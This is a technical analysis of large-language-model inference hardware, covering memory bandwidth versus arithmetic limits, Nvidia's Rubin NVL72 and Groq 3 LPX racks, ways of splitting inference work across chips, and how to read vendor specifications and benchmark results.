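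Ma and Patterson report that computing speed rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, so machine balance, the ratio of the two, rose nearly fivefold. They expect the gap to keep growing. A check on more recent chips should use the shorter number formats that AI models run in. Singh gives the specifications of the H100 and its successor, the B200, and Nvidia gives those of Rubin.

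| Nvidia GPU | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | 16-bit operations per second | 16-bit balance | 8-bit operations per second | 8-bit balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 0.99 quadrillion | 295 | 1.98 quadrillion | 591 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 2.25 quadrillion | 281 | 4.5 quadrillion | 563 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 4 quadrillion | 208 | 17.5 quadrillion | 911 |

Between the H100 and Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 5.7-fold, while arithmetic speed grew 8.8-fold for 8-bit numbers and fourfold for 16-bit numbers. The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth has therefore widened for operators who have moved to 8-bit arithmetic and narrowed for those still using 16-bit. In these chips, the long-run trend of arithmetic speed outgrowing bandwidth continues only in the shorter formats.

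Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, go further than a trend. Their August 2026 review covers GPUs, custom chips and experimental designs, and concludes that the decisive constraint on accelerating language models is memory rather than arithmetic. Much of the case is the roofline reasoning above, so it should not count as independent confirmation. (This Singh is not the author of the KV cache paper.)

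Moving data also uses energy. Fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an operation on the chip takes a few. Those figures are for a much older generation of chips, and the ratio will differ for HBM. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, moving data can account for most of the electricity used even when it doesn't limit speed.

In *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year research roadmap, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) also call data movement the dominant bottleneck. Several of them work for companies that sell processors or memory, including Nvidia, AMD and SK Hynix.

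### When arithmetic is the limit

In prefill, the tokens of a prompt share each reading of the weights, as users in a batch do. With Gemma on Rubin, a prompt of more than about 456 new tokens is compute-bound. For 10,000 new tokens, the chip needs 1.6 milliseconds to read the weights and at least 35 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The two times can be much closer when most of the prompt is already cached. The agent session that *DualPath* describes had only about 300 new tokens to process, so on this model and chip the two times would be within a factor of two of each other.

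Most jobs include both prefill and decode, so it helps to compare how much of the chip's time each phase takes. The lawyer's contract had 20,000 tokens and the summary 500. Prefill would take about 111 milliseconds, including attention. A Rubin GPU could decode for 103 such conversations at once, with each step taking about 15 milliseconds. One conversation's share of that time is 0.14 milliseconds per token, or 72 milliseconds for the whole summary. Prefill, which is compute-bound, would therefore take about 60% of the chip time for this job. The lawyer would still spend most of the wait on decode, since the 500 steps take over seven seconds.

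At this contract length, the two shares are equal when the answer is about 770 tokens long. A reasoning model that wrote 5,000 tokens would use more than 700 milliseconds of decode time, and memory would be the main limit. Memory would also be the main limit if the operator had kept the contract's KV cache from an earlier question. The claim that memory limits "most inference work" therefore depends on how much new text users send, how much the model writes, and how often the system can reuse old caches.

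*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that long-running agents have made workloads increasingly input-heavy and that prefill still takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek redesigned the model to use 8 billion weights per token in prefill, half as many as in decode. It also cut the size of the model's cache, so it was treating both arithmetic and memory as constraints.

Decode can also reach the compute limit if batches are large and contexts are short. For Llama-3-70B on H100s with 16-bit numbers, this can happen only with contexts up to about 1,400 tokens. At 500 tokens per user, it takes about 450 simultaneous users. A service that sorts short customer messages might run like that, but a chatbot with long conversations would not. Singh concludes that decode is memory-bound "everywhere that matters", while Patel and Singh count the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a dense model's weights,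 as compute-bound at large batch sizes. Both can be right about the same step, because compute may limit the weight calculations while memory limits attention. With large batches, it is therefore safer to apply the roofline rule to each part separately and add the times.

Diffusion models, which refine a whole draft at once, are another exception. *CDLM* (2025) modeled arithmetic intensity for a 512-token prompt and a 256-token answer. Ordinary decoding had an intensity of about 1 with one user and 71 with 128 users, both memory-bound. A plain diffusion model reached 439 with one user, which made it compute-bound.

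Newer designs fall in between, working on a block of tokens at a time and keeping a KV cache for the finished blocks. With blocks of 32 tokens, they had an intensity of 31 for one user, and they become compute-bound at around eight users. Ma and Patterson's view that diffusion raises only the demand for computation therefore fits the plain version better than the block version.

A compute-bound model can still be slow. On school mathematics problems, the plain diffusion model Dream-7B produced 4.1 tokens per second, while a version retrained to work in blocks, with a cache and fewer refinement steps, produced 51.7.

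### How precision, compression and speculative decoding change the result

Lower precision reduces the number of bytes read, but the gain depends on whether weights or caches make up most of them. Moving Gemma's weights from 8 to 4 bits would nearly double the speed for one user with a short prompt. With 155 users at 10,000 tokens each, it would speed up the step by less than 6%, because caches make up most of the data read. Storing those caches in 8 bits instead of 16 would make the same step 1.8 times as fast, or let the operator serve twice as many users at the old speed. Singh's calculations for Llama-3-70B on a B200, at 128,000 tokens, follow the same pattern. A 2-bit cache makes decoding 1.25 times as fast with one user and 4.8 times as fast with 32. Those figures are upper bounds and don't account for any loss in answer quality.

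If the weights and the arithmetic both move from 8 to 4 bits, the break-even batch stays at about 456. Rubin's dense arithmetic speed doubles and the weight traffic halves, so the computing time and the time to read the weights both halve.

Model designers can also design models to need a smaller cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, the Pro version needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, and 27% of the arithmetic per token. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the part of the cache that grows with the conversation takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/92 of what Gemma's global layers store at 16 bits. A million tokens need 0.89 gigabytes, plus a fixed amount for the most recent text. If Gemma's whole cache took 890 bytes per token, it would reach the 67-megabyte threshold at about 76,000 tokens instead of 75 tokens, so decoding could be compute-bound in conversations of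 ordinary length.

That model also uses sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only selected parts of the stored context. The operator must therefore calculate how many users fit from the bytes stored, and the speed from the bytes read per step. Sparse attention reduces only the bytes read. It also reduces arithmetic, and going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context raises the model's decode arithmetic by only a quarter.

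Speculative decoding generates more tokens each time the model and its cache are read from memory, without changing either. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in parallel (Yildirim, Huang and Chen, 2026, *A3C3*). The rule for rejecting guesses keeps the statistical distribution of the answers the same as it would be without the draft model.

If the main model processes five tokens at a time for a single Gemma user, the arithmetic rises from 3.5 to about 18 microseconds, which is still far less than the 1.6 milliseconds spent reading the weights. If three tokens are accepted on average, the user gets the answer almost three times as fast, before counting the time the draft model takes. But each user now needs five times as much arithmetic per pass, so the break-even batch, counting only the weights, falls from 456 users to about 91. Beyond that,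 every rejected guess takes time that the chip could have spent on another user's answer.

Tests on real hardware show the same decline. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that the relative gain shrank as batches grew, and shrank more for larger models. *JS²* (2026) tested A100s and the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and found that the gain turned into a loss as batches grew, even when the draft was only one token long, though the A100 could serve larger batches before this happened. A buyer who tests speculative decoding with one user at a time will therefore overestimate its benefit to a busy service.

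## How a rack of chips divides the work of inference

The largest open models are too big to fit in one AI processor's memory. DeepSeek R1 has about 669 billion weights in its feed-forward layers alone, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026). At 8 bits per weight, those layers take up 669 gigabytes, more than twice the 288 gigabytes of memory on a Rubin GPU. A 2-trillion-parameter model, the size Nvidia uses in its projections, takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight.

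Long agent sessions also need memory for their KV caches. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) analyzes a possible future model whose cache takes about 209 kilobytes per token. One session of 128,000 tokens would fill about 27 gigabytes, and the caches from eleven such sessions would exceed a Rubin GPU's memory even without the model's weights. How operators spread the weights and caches across chips affects the speed of every answer.

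### Tensor and expert parallelism

The simplest way to fit a model across several chips is to give each chip a few whole layers. Each token then passes from chip to chip, as on an assembly line. This adds memory but does not speed up one user's answer, because only one chip at a time works on that user's token.

Tensor parallelism speeds up inference by giving each chip a slice of every weight matrix. The chips multiply their slices at the same time and combine the partial results before going on. Eight chips can read the weights in an eighth of the time, but they have to exchange results in every layer.

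Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block in addition to attention, and this block processes each token separately. The experts are parallel versions of the block, and each chip holds different ones. The system sends each token's data to the chips that hold its chosen experts (8 of 256 in DeepSeek-V3) and collects the results. Usually, each GPU also keeps a full copy of the attention weights and the caches for its own users.

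Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FastAFD*, ran three open models on a GB200 NVL72, an earlier Nvidia rack, with the experts spread over 4 to 64 GPUs. The best setting, which was 16 or 32 GPUs in every standard test, produced 22 to 114% more tokens per GPU than the four-GPU setting. With fewer experts on each GPU, more memory was free for caches, so the batches could be larger. The chips were the same throughout, so their peak arithmetic speed can't explain the difference. These results are some of the best public evidence for JPR's claim that inference depends on the whole system.

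### Why delay can matter more than bandwidth

The time to send data between two chips has a fixed part and a part that depends on size. Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives the formula:

*Transfer time = A + N ÷ B,*

where A is the delay before the first bit arrives, N is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth of the link.

Between layers, DeepSeek R1 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 7 kilobytes at 8 bits. According to Hadidi, the links between Rubin GPUs in a rack carry 1.5 terabytes per second in each direction, and links of this kind have a delay of 0.5 to 2 microseconds before data starts to arrive. Sending one token's data takes about 5 nanoseconds, while the delay is at least 500 nanoseconds, so doubling the bandwidth would cut the total time by about half a percent. A message has to hold about 105 tokens before sending the data takes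 as long as the shortest delay, so bandwidth matters mainly for large batches.

The delays add up because the layers have to run in order. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and each token's data goes out to the experts and back in every one, which makes 116 transfers. The delays total 58 microseconds per token if each transfer takes 0.5 microseconds, and 464 if each takes 4, which is Hadidi's estimate for links outside the rack's own network. A service that promises each user 1,000 tokens per second has 1,000 microseconds to produce each token, so delays on the slower links would take up nearly half the time. Software can hide the delays by working on one half of a batch while the other half's data is in transit, but it can't split a single user's token this way.

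### The Groq 3 LPX rack

Nvidia sells Groq 3 LPX for small-batch work, as a companion to its main rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. An LPX rack has 256 chips, which Nvidia calls LPUs, in 32 trays of eight. Nvidia lists 500 megabytes of SRAM per chip, or 128 gigabytes per rack, and the chips have no HBM.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Groq 3 LPX |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 GPUs | 256 LPUs |
| Memory for weights and caches | 20.7 terabytes of HBM4 | 128 gigabytes of SRAM |
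| Memory bandwidth, petabytes per second | 1.4 | 40 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,260 quadrillion | 315 quadrillion |
| Machine balance, operations per byte | 911 | 8 |

Nvidia has also given 1.6 petabytes per second for the NVL72, which matches the older specification for Rubin.

LPX has a balance of 8, so with 8-bit weights its break-even batch is about four users, compared with 456 on Rubin. Beyond four users, arithmetic speed limits the work on the weights, so LPX gains little from the large batches that make a GPU economical.

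The LPX compiler, the software that prepares a model to run on the rack, schedules every transfer before the job starts. It has the layout of all the chips and links in advance, so it can fix the clock cycle at which each 320-byte block leaves one chip and arrives at the next. In an ordinary network, the hardware chooses links, checks that receivers are ready and settles conflicts while the job is running. Nvidia says an LPX chip can send the first 320 bytes of a result while it is still calculating the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the delay between chips as 350 nanoseconds.

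Gemma 4 31B shows why Nvidia needs such short delays. If the LPX chips read the model's 30.7 gigabytes of weights one after another, at 150 terabytes per second each, it would take 205 microseconds per token. With all 256 chips reading at once, it would take less than one microsecond. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the rack averaged about 291 microseconds per token, and Nvidia attributes the speed partly to heavy use of tensor parallelism. Reading the weights therefore probably took a small part of that time, and coordination between chips took much more.

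The drawback is capacity. A 31-billion-parameter model at 8 bits has 31 gigabytes of weights, which fill 62 chips, or about a quarter of a rack. A 2-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits has 1,000 gigabytes of weights. Four Rubin GPUs could hold them, but they would fill 2,000 of these chips, or 7.8 racks. An operator would have to install eight racks, which would leave only 24 gigabytes for caches and everything else. Common 4-bit formats also store a scale factor for each small block of weights, which adds at least 6% and would require a ninth rack.

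### Prefill on one machine, decode on another

When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the KV cache crosses the link between them once per request, or once per turn in a longer conversation.

If Gemma processes the lawyer's 20,000-token contract, prefill takes about 111 milliseconds on a Rubin GPU and produces a cache of about 2.5 gigabytes. Transferring the cache takes 12 milliseconds at 200 gigabytes per second, Hadidi's figure for a Rubin GPU's connection outside its rack, and about 200 milliseconds over an ordinary 100-gigabit link.

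Software determines how much of this transfer time the lawyer notices. Mooncake, which serves the Kimi chatbot, sends the cache layer by layer during prefill, so nearly all of the transfer would be over by the end of prefill on the fast link, while close to 90 milliseconds would remain on the slow link. A connector for the widely used serving software vLLM instead fetches the cache after prefill, which adds the full transfer time to the wait for the first word, according to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026).

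Separating prefill from decode keeps long prompts from delaying other users' answers and lets the operator buy different hardware for each phase. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports that prefill draws 70 to 100% of a GPU's peak power and decode 20 to 40%. Separation suits large services whose users send long, mostly new prompts.

The same paper notes that powerful prefill chips make less sense when most of the prompt is already cached, because the work is then mainly moving caches. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) adds that the split can be counterproductive on clusters of one or a few servers and helps less with small models and long outputs.

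In Nvidia's version, the NVL72 does the prefill and LPX does all the decode, with the weights held in SRAM. After loading Gemma, an LPX rack has 97 gigabytes of SRAM left, enough for ten conversations of 100,000 tokens with a 16-bit cache. A single Rubin GPU has room for 28 such conversations. This arrangement therefore suits small models and customers who will pay for speed.

### Attention on GPUs, feed-forward layers on a second chip

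An operator can also split decode itself, so that GPUs run attention and other chips run the feed-forward layers. With NVL72 and LPX, each layer goes as follows:

1. The GPU reads the user's KV cache and computes attention.
2. It sends the token's intermediate result, called an activation, to the LPX rack.
3. The LPX chips run the feed-forward block, or the chosen experts, and return the result.
4. The GPU starts the next layer.

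Activations therefore cross the link twice per layer for every token. To keep both racks busy, software divides users into small groups, and the GPUs work on one group while the LPUs work on another. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia also needs a bridge chip between the GPUs and LPUs, because LPUs, unlike GPUs, follow a fixed timetable.

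Separating attention from feed-forward work is useful because attention work grows with the length of the conversation, while feed-forward work per token stays the same. StorageReview notes that the number of LPX racks therefore depends on the model, not on conversation length. Combining tokens from many attention GPUs also lets each expert process more tokens each time its weights are read. Hadidi cites a report from ByteDance that the method runs on nearly 10,000 of the company's GPUs.

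Whether it beats ordinary expert parallelism is less clear. Earlier tests found gains of up to 90%, but against systems that spread the experts over only a few GPUs. Fu and colleagues used GPUs for both jobs and compared the split with the best expert-parallel setting for each workload. Without speculative decoding, output per GPU was between 0.99 and 1.17 times the baseline. They explain the result as a product:

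*Speedup = batch gain × overlap gain × r ÷ (r + 1),*

where r is the number of attention servers for each feed-forward server. The batch gain comes from the memory that attention GPUs no longer need for expert weights. The overlap gain comes from running the experts at the same time as attention. The last term is the cost of feed-forward servers, which hold no user's cache and produce no tokens of their own.

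For Qwen3 with 16,000 tokens of context, the best ratio was 11 attention servers to 1 feed-forward server. Each attention GPU produced 1.28 times as much as a baseline GPU. Counting the feed-forward server, average output per GPU was 1.28 × 11/12, or about 1.17 times the baseline. MiniMax-M2.5 has lighter experts, so moving them to separate servers saved little time, and output roughly matched the baseline.

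Fu and colleagues calculate that SRAM chips such as LPX could raise the speedup to 2.48 in the best case, with speculative decoding. That figure is a ceiling because they assume that the feed-forward work takes no time. It also measures output per GPU, so it leaves out the cost of the LPX racks.

Hadidi did count the second chip's power, in a model covering four possible future language models and four types of chip. When both designs used a single type of chip, splitting decode changed useful output per kilowatt by −10.4% to +8.1%. No advantage remained when Hadidi varied the hardware specifications. Hadidi capped the comparisons at 128 kilowatts and assumed that each LPX tray uses about 3 kilowatts. That allows about 42 trays, with a total of about 170 gigabytes of SRAM. This is far too little for these models, so the search never chose LPX for the feed-forward work.

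Those results are a poor guide to the market LPX is meant for, because the main comparisons asked for only 20 tokens per second per user. Nvidia promotes LPX for 400 and above. (Hadidi wrote the paper independently while working for two chip companies. One of them, d-Matrix, makes a chip in the comparison.)

An operator with only GPUs should first try spreading the experts more widely, which provides most of the benefit. Adding LPX for the feed-forward layers makes sense mainly for large models with long contexts, and only if customers will pay enough for fast answers to cover the cost of the extra racks.

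### A small model drafts, a large model checks

Nvidia's third arrangement splits speculative decoding between the racks. LPX runs the draft model, and the NVL72 runs the large model that checks the draft tokens. Each rack keeps its own KV cache, so only draft tokens and rejections cross the link. The racks exchange messages once per round of drafting instead of once per layer.

A tray has 4 gigabytes of SRAM, enough for a draft model of a few billion parameters at 8 bits. An operator can therefore start with far fewer LPX chips than the large model's feed-forward layers would need. This arrangement works best when the text is easy to predict, as code often is, and when batches are small.

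The table shows the data that would cross the link if DeepSeek-V3 summarized the lawyer's contract in 500 tokens. The assumptions are an 8-bit cache of 35 kilobytes per token, one copy of each activation sent at 8 bits and returned at 16, and three tokens gained per round of drafting.

| Division of work | What crosses the link | Transfers | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill and decode | KV cache | 1 | 0.70 gigabytes |
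| Attention and feed-forward | Activations | 58,000 | 0.62 gigabytes |
| Drafting and checking | Draft tokens and rejections | about 330 | a few kilobytes |

Handing over the cache moves almost the same amount of data as splitting attention from the feed-forward layers. The cache transfer needs a link with high bandwidth, but the split involves 58,000 small transfers, so low latency matters more.

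### Are SRAM chips too small for large models?

A 2-trillion-parameter model takes 2,000 LPUs or four GPUs, which supports Ma and Patterson's objection that language models outgrew SRAM-only designs. Using more chips also adds steps across the network. Ma and Patterson instead favor fewer chips with more memory each, partly because smaller systems communicate faster and fail less often.

Nvidia's pairing of LPX with GPUs solves part of the SRAM capacity problem. Running attention on the GPUs moves the caches out of SRAM, so longer conversations no longer fill it. But most of the weights stay there, because feed-forward layers account for 95 to 99% of the total size of the large open models that StorageReview examined. DeepSeek R1 would still need five or six LPX racks, and the 2-trillion-parameter model would need eight. Drafting avoids the problem because the large model stays in HBM.

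The rack also contains ordinary DRAM, which Nvidia lists at 12 terabytes, almost a hundred times the SRAM. It could hold the caches of idle conversations, but it is much too slow for weights in use. If a tray's 384 gigabytes came as six standard modules, each with the 51 gigabytes per second that Ma and Patterson give, the tray could read about 0.3 terabytes per second from DRAM, compared with 1,200 terabytes per second from SRAM.

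The objection therefore holds for SRAM chips on their own, and Nvidia's product line is consistent with it. The pairing has not been shown to be economical for the largest models. The public test used a 31-billion-parameter model that fits in one rack, and Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia did not discuss trillion-parameter models in its August presentation. Nvidia's figures for 2-trillion-parameter models are projections. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's own performance curves show total efficiency falling as more of the work moves to LPUs.

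### Idle machines

Dividing the work also creates separate groups of machines, and the right size for each group changes with the traffic. In the lawyer's example, each request needs about 111 milliseconds of prefill and 72 milliseconds of decode. An operator with 100 GPUs could assign 60 to prefill and 40 to decode and serve about 540 such requests per second.

Suppose users then switch to a reasoning model of the same size that writes 5,000 tokens per answer. Each request now needs about 720 milliseconds of decode time, so the 40 decode GPUs can handle only 55 requests per second, and the prefill GPUs are idle 90% of the time. Reassigning GPUs from prefill to decode would raise throughput to about 120 requests per second. *BanaServe* (2025) measured the same kind of imbalance in real systems, including cases where one group ran short of memory while the other had plenty free.

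The best ratio of attention servers to feed-forward servers also varies with context length and the use of speculative decoding. For Qwen3, it rose from 5:1 at 4,000 tokens of context to 11:1 at 16,000. Speculative decoding lowered it to between 2:1 and 5:1 because the experts had to process every draft token.

An operator can reassign GPUs in software, but has few other uses for a rack of specialized chips. Hadidi estimated that choosing hardware before knowing which models it will run leads to a median loss of 36% of useful output. Adjusting the size of each group and the division of work on the same hardware cut the loss to 9%. Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, in 2025, but soon replaced it on its roadmap with LPX, which speeds up decode.

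### Cache transfer delays

Agents make cache transfers a recurring source of delay. With 100,000 tokens of history, Gemma's cache is about 9 gigabytes. Sending it takes 45 milliseconds at 200 gigabytes per second and 0.7 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. Resending the whole cache on each of 100 turns would add more than a minute to the task over the slower link.

Keeping each session on the same decode machine avoids most of these transfers. Even with this approach, a simulation in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* found that the cache was missing from decode memory on 7.6% of turns. Nvidia says its Dynamo software sends requests to machines that already hold the relevant cache, but the paper reports that Dynamo does not take cache location into account when it chooses a decode machine. A buyer should test Dynamo with multi-turn sessions.

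### Failures that stop a whole rack

When many chips share one model, one chip's failure can stop all the others. Suppose each chip has a one in 100,000 chance of failing on a given day. A model on four GPUs would lose a chip about once in 68 years, and a model on 2,000 LPUs about once every 50 days. The LPX timetable also works only if every chip is in its place, so after a failure the operator needs a spare chip or a new timetable.

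The most efficient arrangement can also be the most fragile. For MiniMax-M2.5 at 16,000 tokens, Fu and colleagues got the best output from the attention split with 17 attention servers and one feed-forward server, filling the rack. If the feed-forward server failed, the other 68 GPUs could not produce a token. Ordinary expert parallelism gave almost the same output with groups of 32 GPUs. The rack has room for two such groups, so a failed GPU would stop only one of them. The eight GPUs left over could serve as spares. Ma and Patterson recommend keeping spares close by because moving a failed job to a distant machine takes longer.

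Two groups in one rack still share its power and cooling. Peddie reports in *Rubin makes inference a rack probem* [sic] that the NVL72 has cable-free trays and network switches that technicians can replace while the rack is running. These features shorten repairs, but a cooling leak could still shut down all 72 GPUs. Any KV caches without a copy elsewhere would be lost, and the system would have to run prefill again for those conversations. Buyers should ask how much of the service stops when one tray fails, and keep enough capacity in a second rack for users who cannot wait.

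## How to compare rack systems and their benchmark results

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 and AMD's Helios had both reached customers by December 2026, while Google still listed its newest TPUs as "coming soon" in mid-November. Helios is specified with more memory and bandwidth than Nvidia's rack, but specifications don't show how fast a system responds or how much each response costs. Benchmark results also depend heavily on how many users share the system during the test.

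### Specifications and delivery status

The table uses the makers' own figures. Nvidia and AMD describe whole racks. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes Google's chips singly and in pods, which are large groups of chips on one fast network. It doesn't give the number of chips per rack, so the table also gives totals for 72 chips of each kind.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | AMD Helios | Google TPU 8t | Google TPU 8i |
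|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training and inference | Training and inference | Training | Inference |
| Chips on one fast network | 72 (one rack) | 72 (one rack) | 9,600 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 active |
| Memory per chip | 288 GB | 432 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth per chip, terabytes per second | 19.2 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 4-bit operations per second, per chip | 35 quadrillion | 40 quadrillion | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
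| Memory, 72 chips | 20.7 TB | 31.1 TB | 15.6 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Bandwidth, 72 chips, petabytes per second | 1.4 | 1.67 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Power | About 2.5 kW per GPU, for a whole site | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Status | Shipped, in full production | First racks running at customers | Announced | Announced |

Google's TPU 8t and 8i both belong to its eighth generation, although Jon Peddie Research cites them as "two TPU generations in one year" to support its rack claim. Google has since added two more designs to that generation, the 8tx for confidential work and the 8i Max for very long contexts, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. Google has therefore split one generation into specialized chips rather than replacing its chips twice as often.

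AMD's lead in memory bandwidth has grown because Nvidia lowered its specification. In its July brochure, AMD claimed up to 6% more bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which is consistent with the 22 terabytes per second that Nvidia listed at the time. Spheron, a GPU cloud company, copied that figure from Nvidia's site on 16 August. By late October, Nvidia listed 19.2 terabytes per second, which puts AMD 21% ahead. Nvidia also reduced the total speed of the links between GPUs in the rack from 260 to 216 terabytes per second. Older comparisons, such as Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, therefore understate AMD's lead.

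Whether AMD's rack or Nvidia's NVL72 calculates faster depends on which Nvidia figure the buyer uses. AMD advertises 2.9 quintillion 4-bit operations per second, up to 15% more than the NVL72. That comparison uses Nvidia's figure for dense models, 2.52 quintillion. Against Nvidia's headline figure of 3.6 quintillion, which is for sparse models, AMD's rack would be 19% slower. The dense figure is the safer basis for an ordinary model. The two companies also use different 4-bit formats, which may affect answer quality differently.

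The TPU 8i holds as much memory as Rubin but has less than half the bandwidth. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that the new TPUs use HBM3e, the generation before HBM4. But Google puts many more chips on one network. A message between the two most distant of 1,024 chips takes 16 hops in Google's earlier three-dimensional grid and at most seven in the 8i's network. The shorter path helps mixture-of-experts models in particular, but a table of memory and arithmetic speeds doesn't show this benefit.

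#### Power

Nvidia's specifications give no power rating for the rack, but the company says a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That works out at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs. Nvidia's GPU count assumes a site built to its own design with a feature called MaxLPS, and an older building might support fewer GPUs. Spheron says people should stop using the widely repeated figure of 166 kilowatts per rack.

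AMD's brochure says only that Helios is liquid-cooled. Gupta and Mugazambi report that Google's newer TPU delivers up to twice the performance per watt of the previous one, Ironwood, but they don't give the wattage of either. Buyers planning a data center need the rack's maximum power draw in writing, because it determines how many racks the site can hold.

#### Announced, in production or shipped

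A buyer faces different risks depending on whether a product has been announced, is in production or has shipped. An announced product's specifications may still change, as Rubin's did. Once a product is in production, all of it may be going to customers who ordered a year ago. Even a shipped rack may spend months in testing before it serves users.

Nvidia described the NVL72 as "available now" in late October and "in full production" in November. According to Peddie, Nvidia also said in November that it had shipped the platform. The companion rack, Groq 3 LPX, went into full production in August, and Nvidia named Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt it. This announcement does not show that Nebius's customers could use the rack at the time.

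Sources disagree on when AMD's Helios rack enters production. The Next Web reported that engineering samples were scheduled for the second half of 2026 and mass production for the second quarter of 2027. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* reported that AMD said the rack was already in production. The most recent account is from early November, when AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that volume shipments of the MI455X had begun in the third quarter and that the first Helios racks were running workloads at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (杨, 2026, *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*).

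The Next Web's schedule now looks out of date, but deliveries are still at an early stage. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta is testing early systems. Su expected Lenovo, HPE, Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to start deliveries as output grew, with a significant increase in the fourth quarter. A smaller company that buys through one of them should ask for its own delivery date.

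Google Cloud listed all four eighth-generation TPUs as "coming soon" in mid-November, and only the older chips, including Ironwood, as generally available. Google may already be using the new chips itself. A cloud customer who needs a TPU now should compare Ironwood with the other systems.

### Five measures of performance

Tokens per second per user measures how fast one person or agent receives an answer once the answer starts. Engineers often call this interactivity.

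Total throughput is the number of tokens per second that the system produces for all users. A buyer has to ask whether the vendor counted input tokens, output tokens or both. Nvidia uses a test with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output per request. Counting both in that test would make the throughput five times the figure for output alone.

Throughput per megawatt is total throughput divided by power. It matters most to operators who cannot get more electricity, because it limits how much they can sell from one site. Vendors may count the power used by the chips alone, the rack, or the whole site including cooling, and counting only the chips gives the highest result.

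Cost per million tokens depends on price as well as speed:

*Cost per million tokens = cost per hour ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour.*

Suppose a rack costs $720 an hour, including electricity and the purchase price spread over its life, and produces 100,000 tokens per second. It makes 360 million tokens an hour, at $2 per million. If customers use only half that capacity, the cost rises to $4 per million. Vendors usually report figures for a busy rack, so buyers should recalculate them for their own expected use.

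The time to finish an agent's task is the measure closest to what a user cares about. An agent works in turns, and each turn may include a wait in the queue, prefill, decode and the use of a tool:

*Task time = queue + prefill + decode + tool time, added up over all turns.*

Nvidia gives the example of an agent that writes 5,000 tokens, which takes about 1.5 seconds at LPX's measured speed and 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. If the agent also spends a minute running software tests, the whole task takes 61.5 seconds instead of 110, so it finishes less than twice as fast even though decode is 34 times as fast.

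### The trade-off between speed and total output

With the same chips, an operator must trade the speed of each user's answer against the number of users served at once. Adding a user to a batch shares each read of the weights among more users, but the extra KV cache makes each step longer for everyone.

The next table shows this for one Rubin GPU running Gemma 4 31B, with 8-bit weights, 16-bit caches and 10,000 tokens of context per user. It uses the bandwidth calculation for decode alone, so a real system would be slower. The power column assumes 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, and the cost column assumes an illustrative price of $10 per GPU-hour.

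| Users | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second per megawatt | Cost per million tokens | Time to write 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 593 | 593 | 0.24 million | $4.68 | 8 seconds |
| 8 | 437 | 3,490 | 1.4 million | $0.79 | 11 seconds |
| 32 | 229 | 7,340 | 2.9 million | $0.38 | 22 seconds |
| 64 | 140 | 8,980 | 3.6 million | $0.31 | 36 seconds |
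| 155 | 67 | 10,300 | 4.1 million | $0.27 | 75 seconds |

Increasing the number of users from one to eight slows each user by about a quarter but makes tokens almost six times cheaper. Each user's speed falls by more than half between 64 and 155 users, while total output rises by only 15%. An operator with these costs would rarely want to run at either end of this range.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this GPU at 593 tokens per second or at 27 cents per million tokens, but no customer would get both at once. A comparison that includes both speed and cost should take them from the same row.

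A system that performs best at one end of the curve may fall behind its competitors at the other. Google says the TPU 8i gives up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, "particularly at low-latency targets" for large mixture-of-experts models. A service that processes documents overnight doesn't need low latency, so its gain should be smaller.

### The 3,431 tokens per second result

Artificial Analysis measured Groq 3 LPX at 3,431 output tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. The next-fastest public service reached 870. This is good evidence that LPX can serve one user extremely fast, but it does not measure how much the rack can produce for many users.

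Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests, one at a time, and took the median. The LPX system was private and not yet released, while the rival services were also handling other customers' requests. Tom's Hardware correctly concludes that the results are not directly comparable. Some of the fourfold difference comes from the hardware and some from the lack of other users, and the test can't show how much each contributed.

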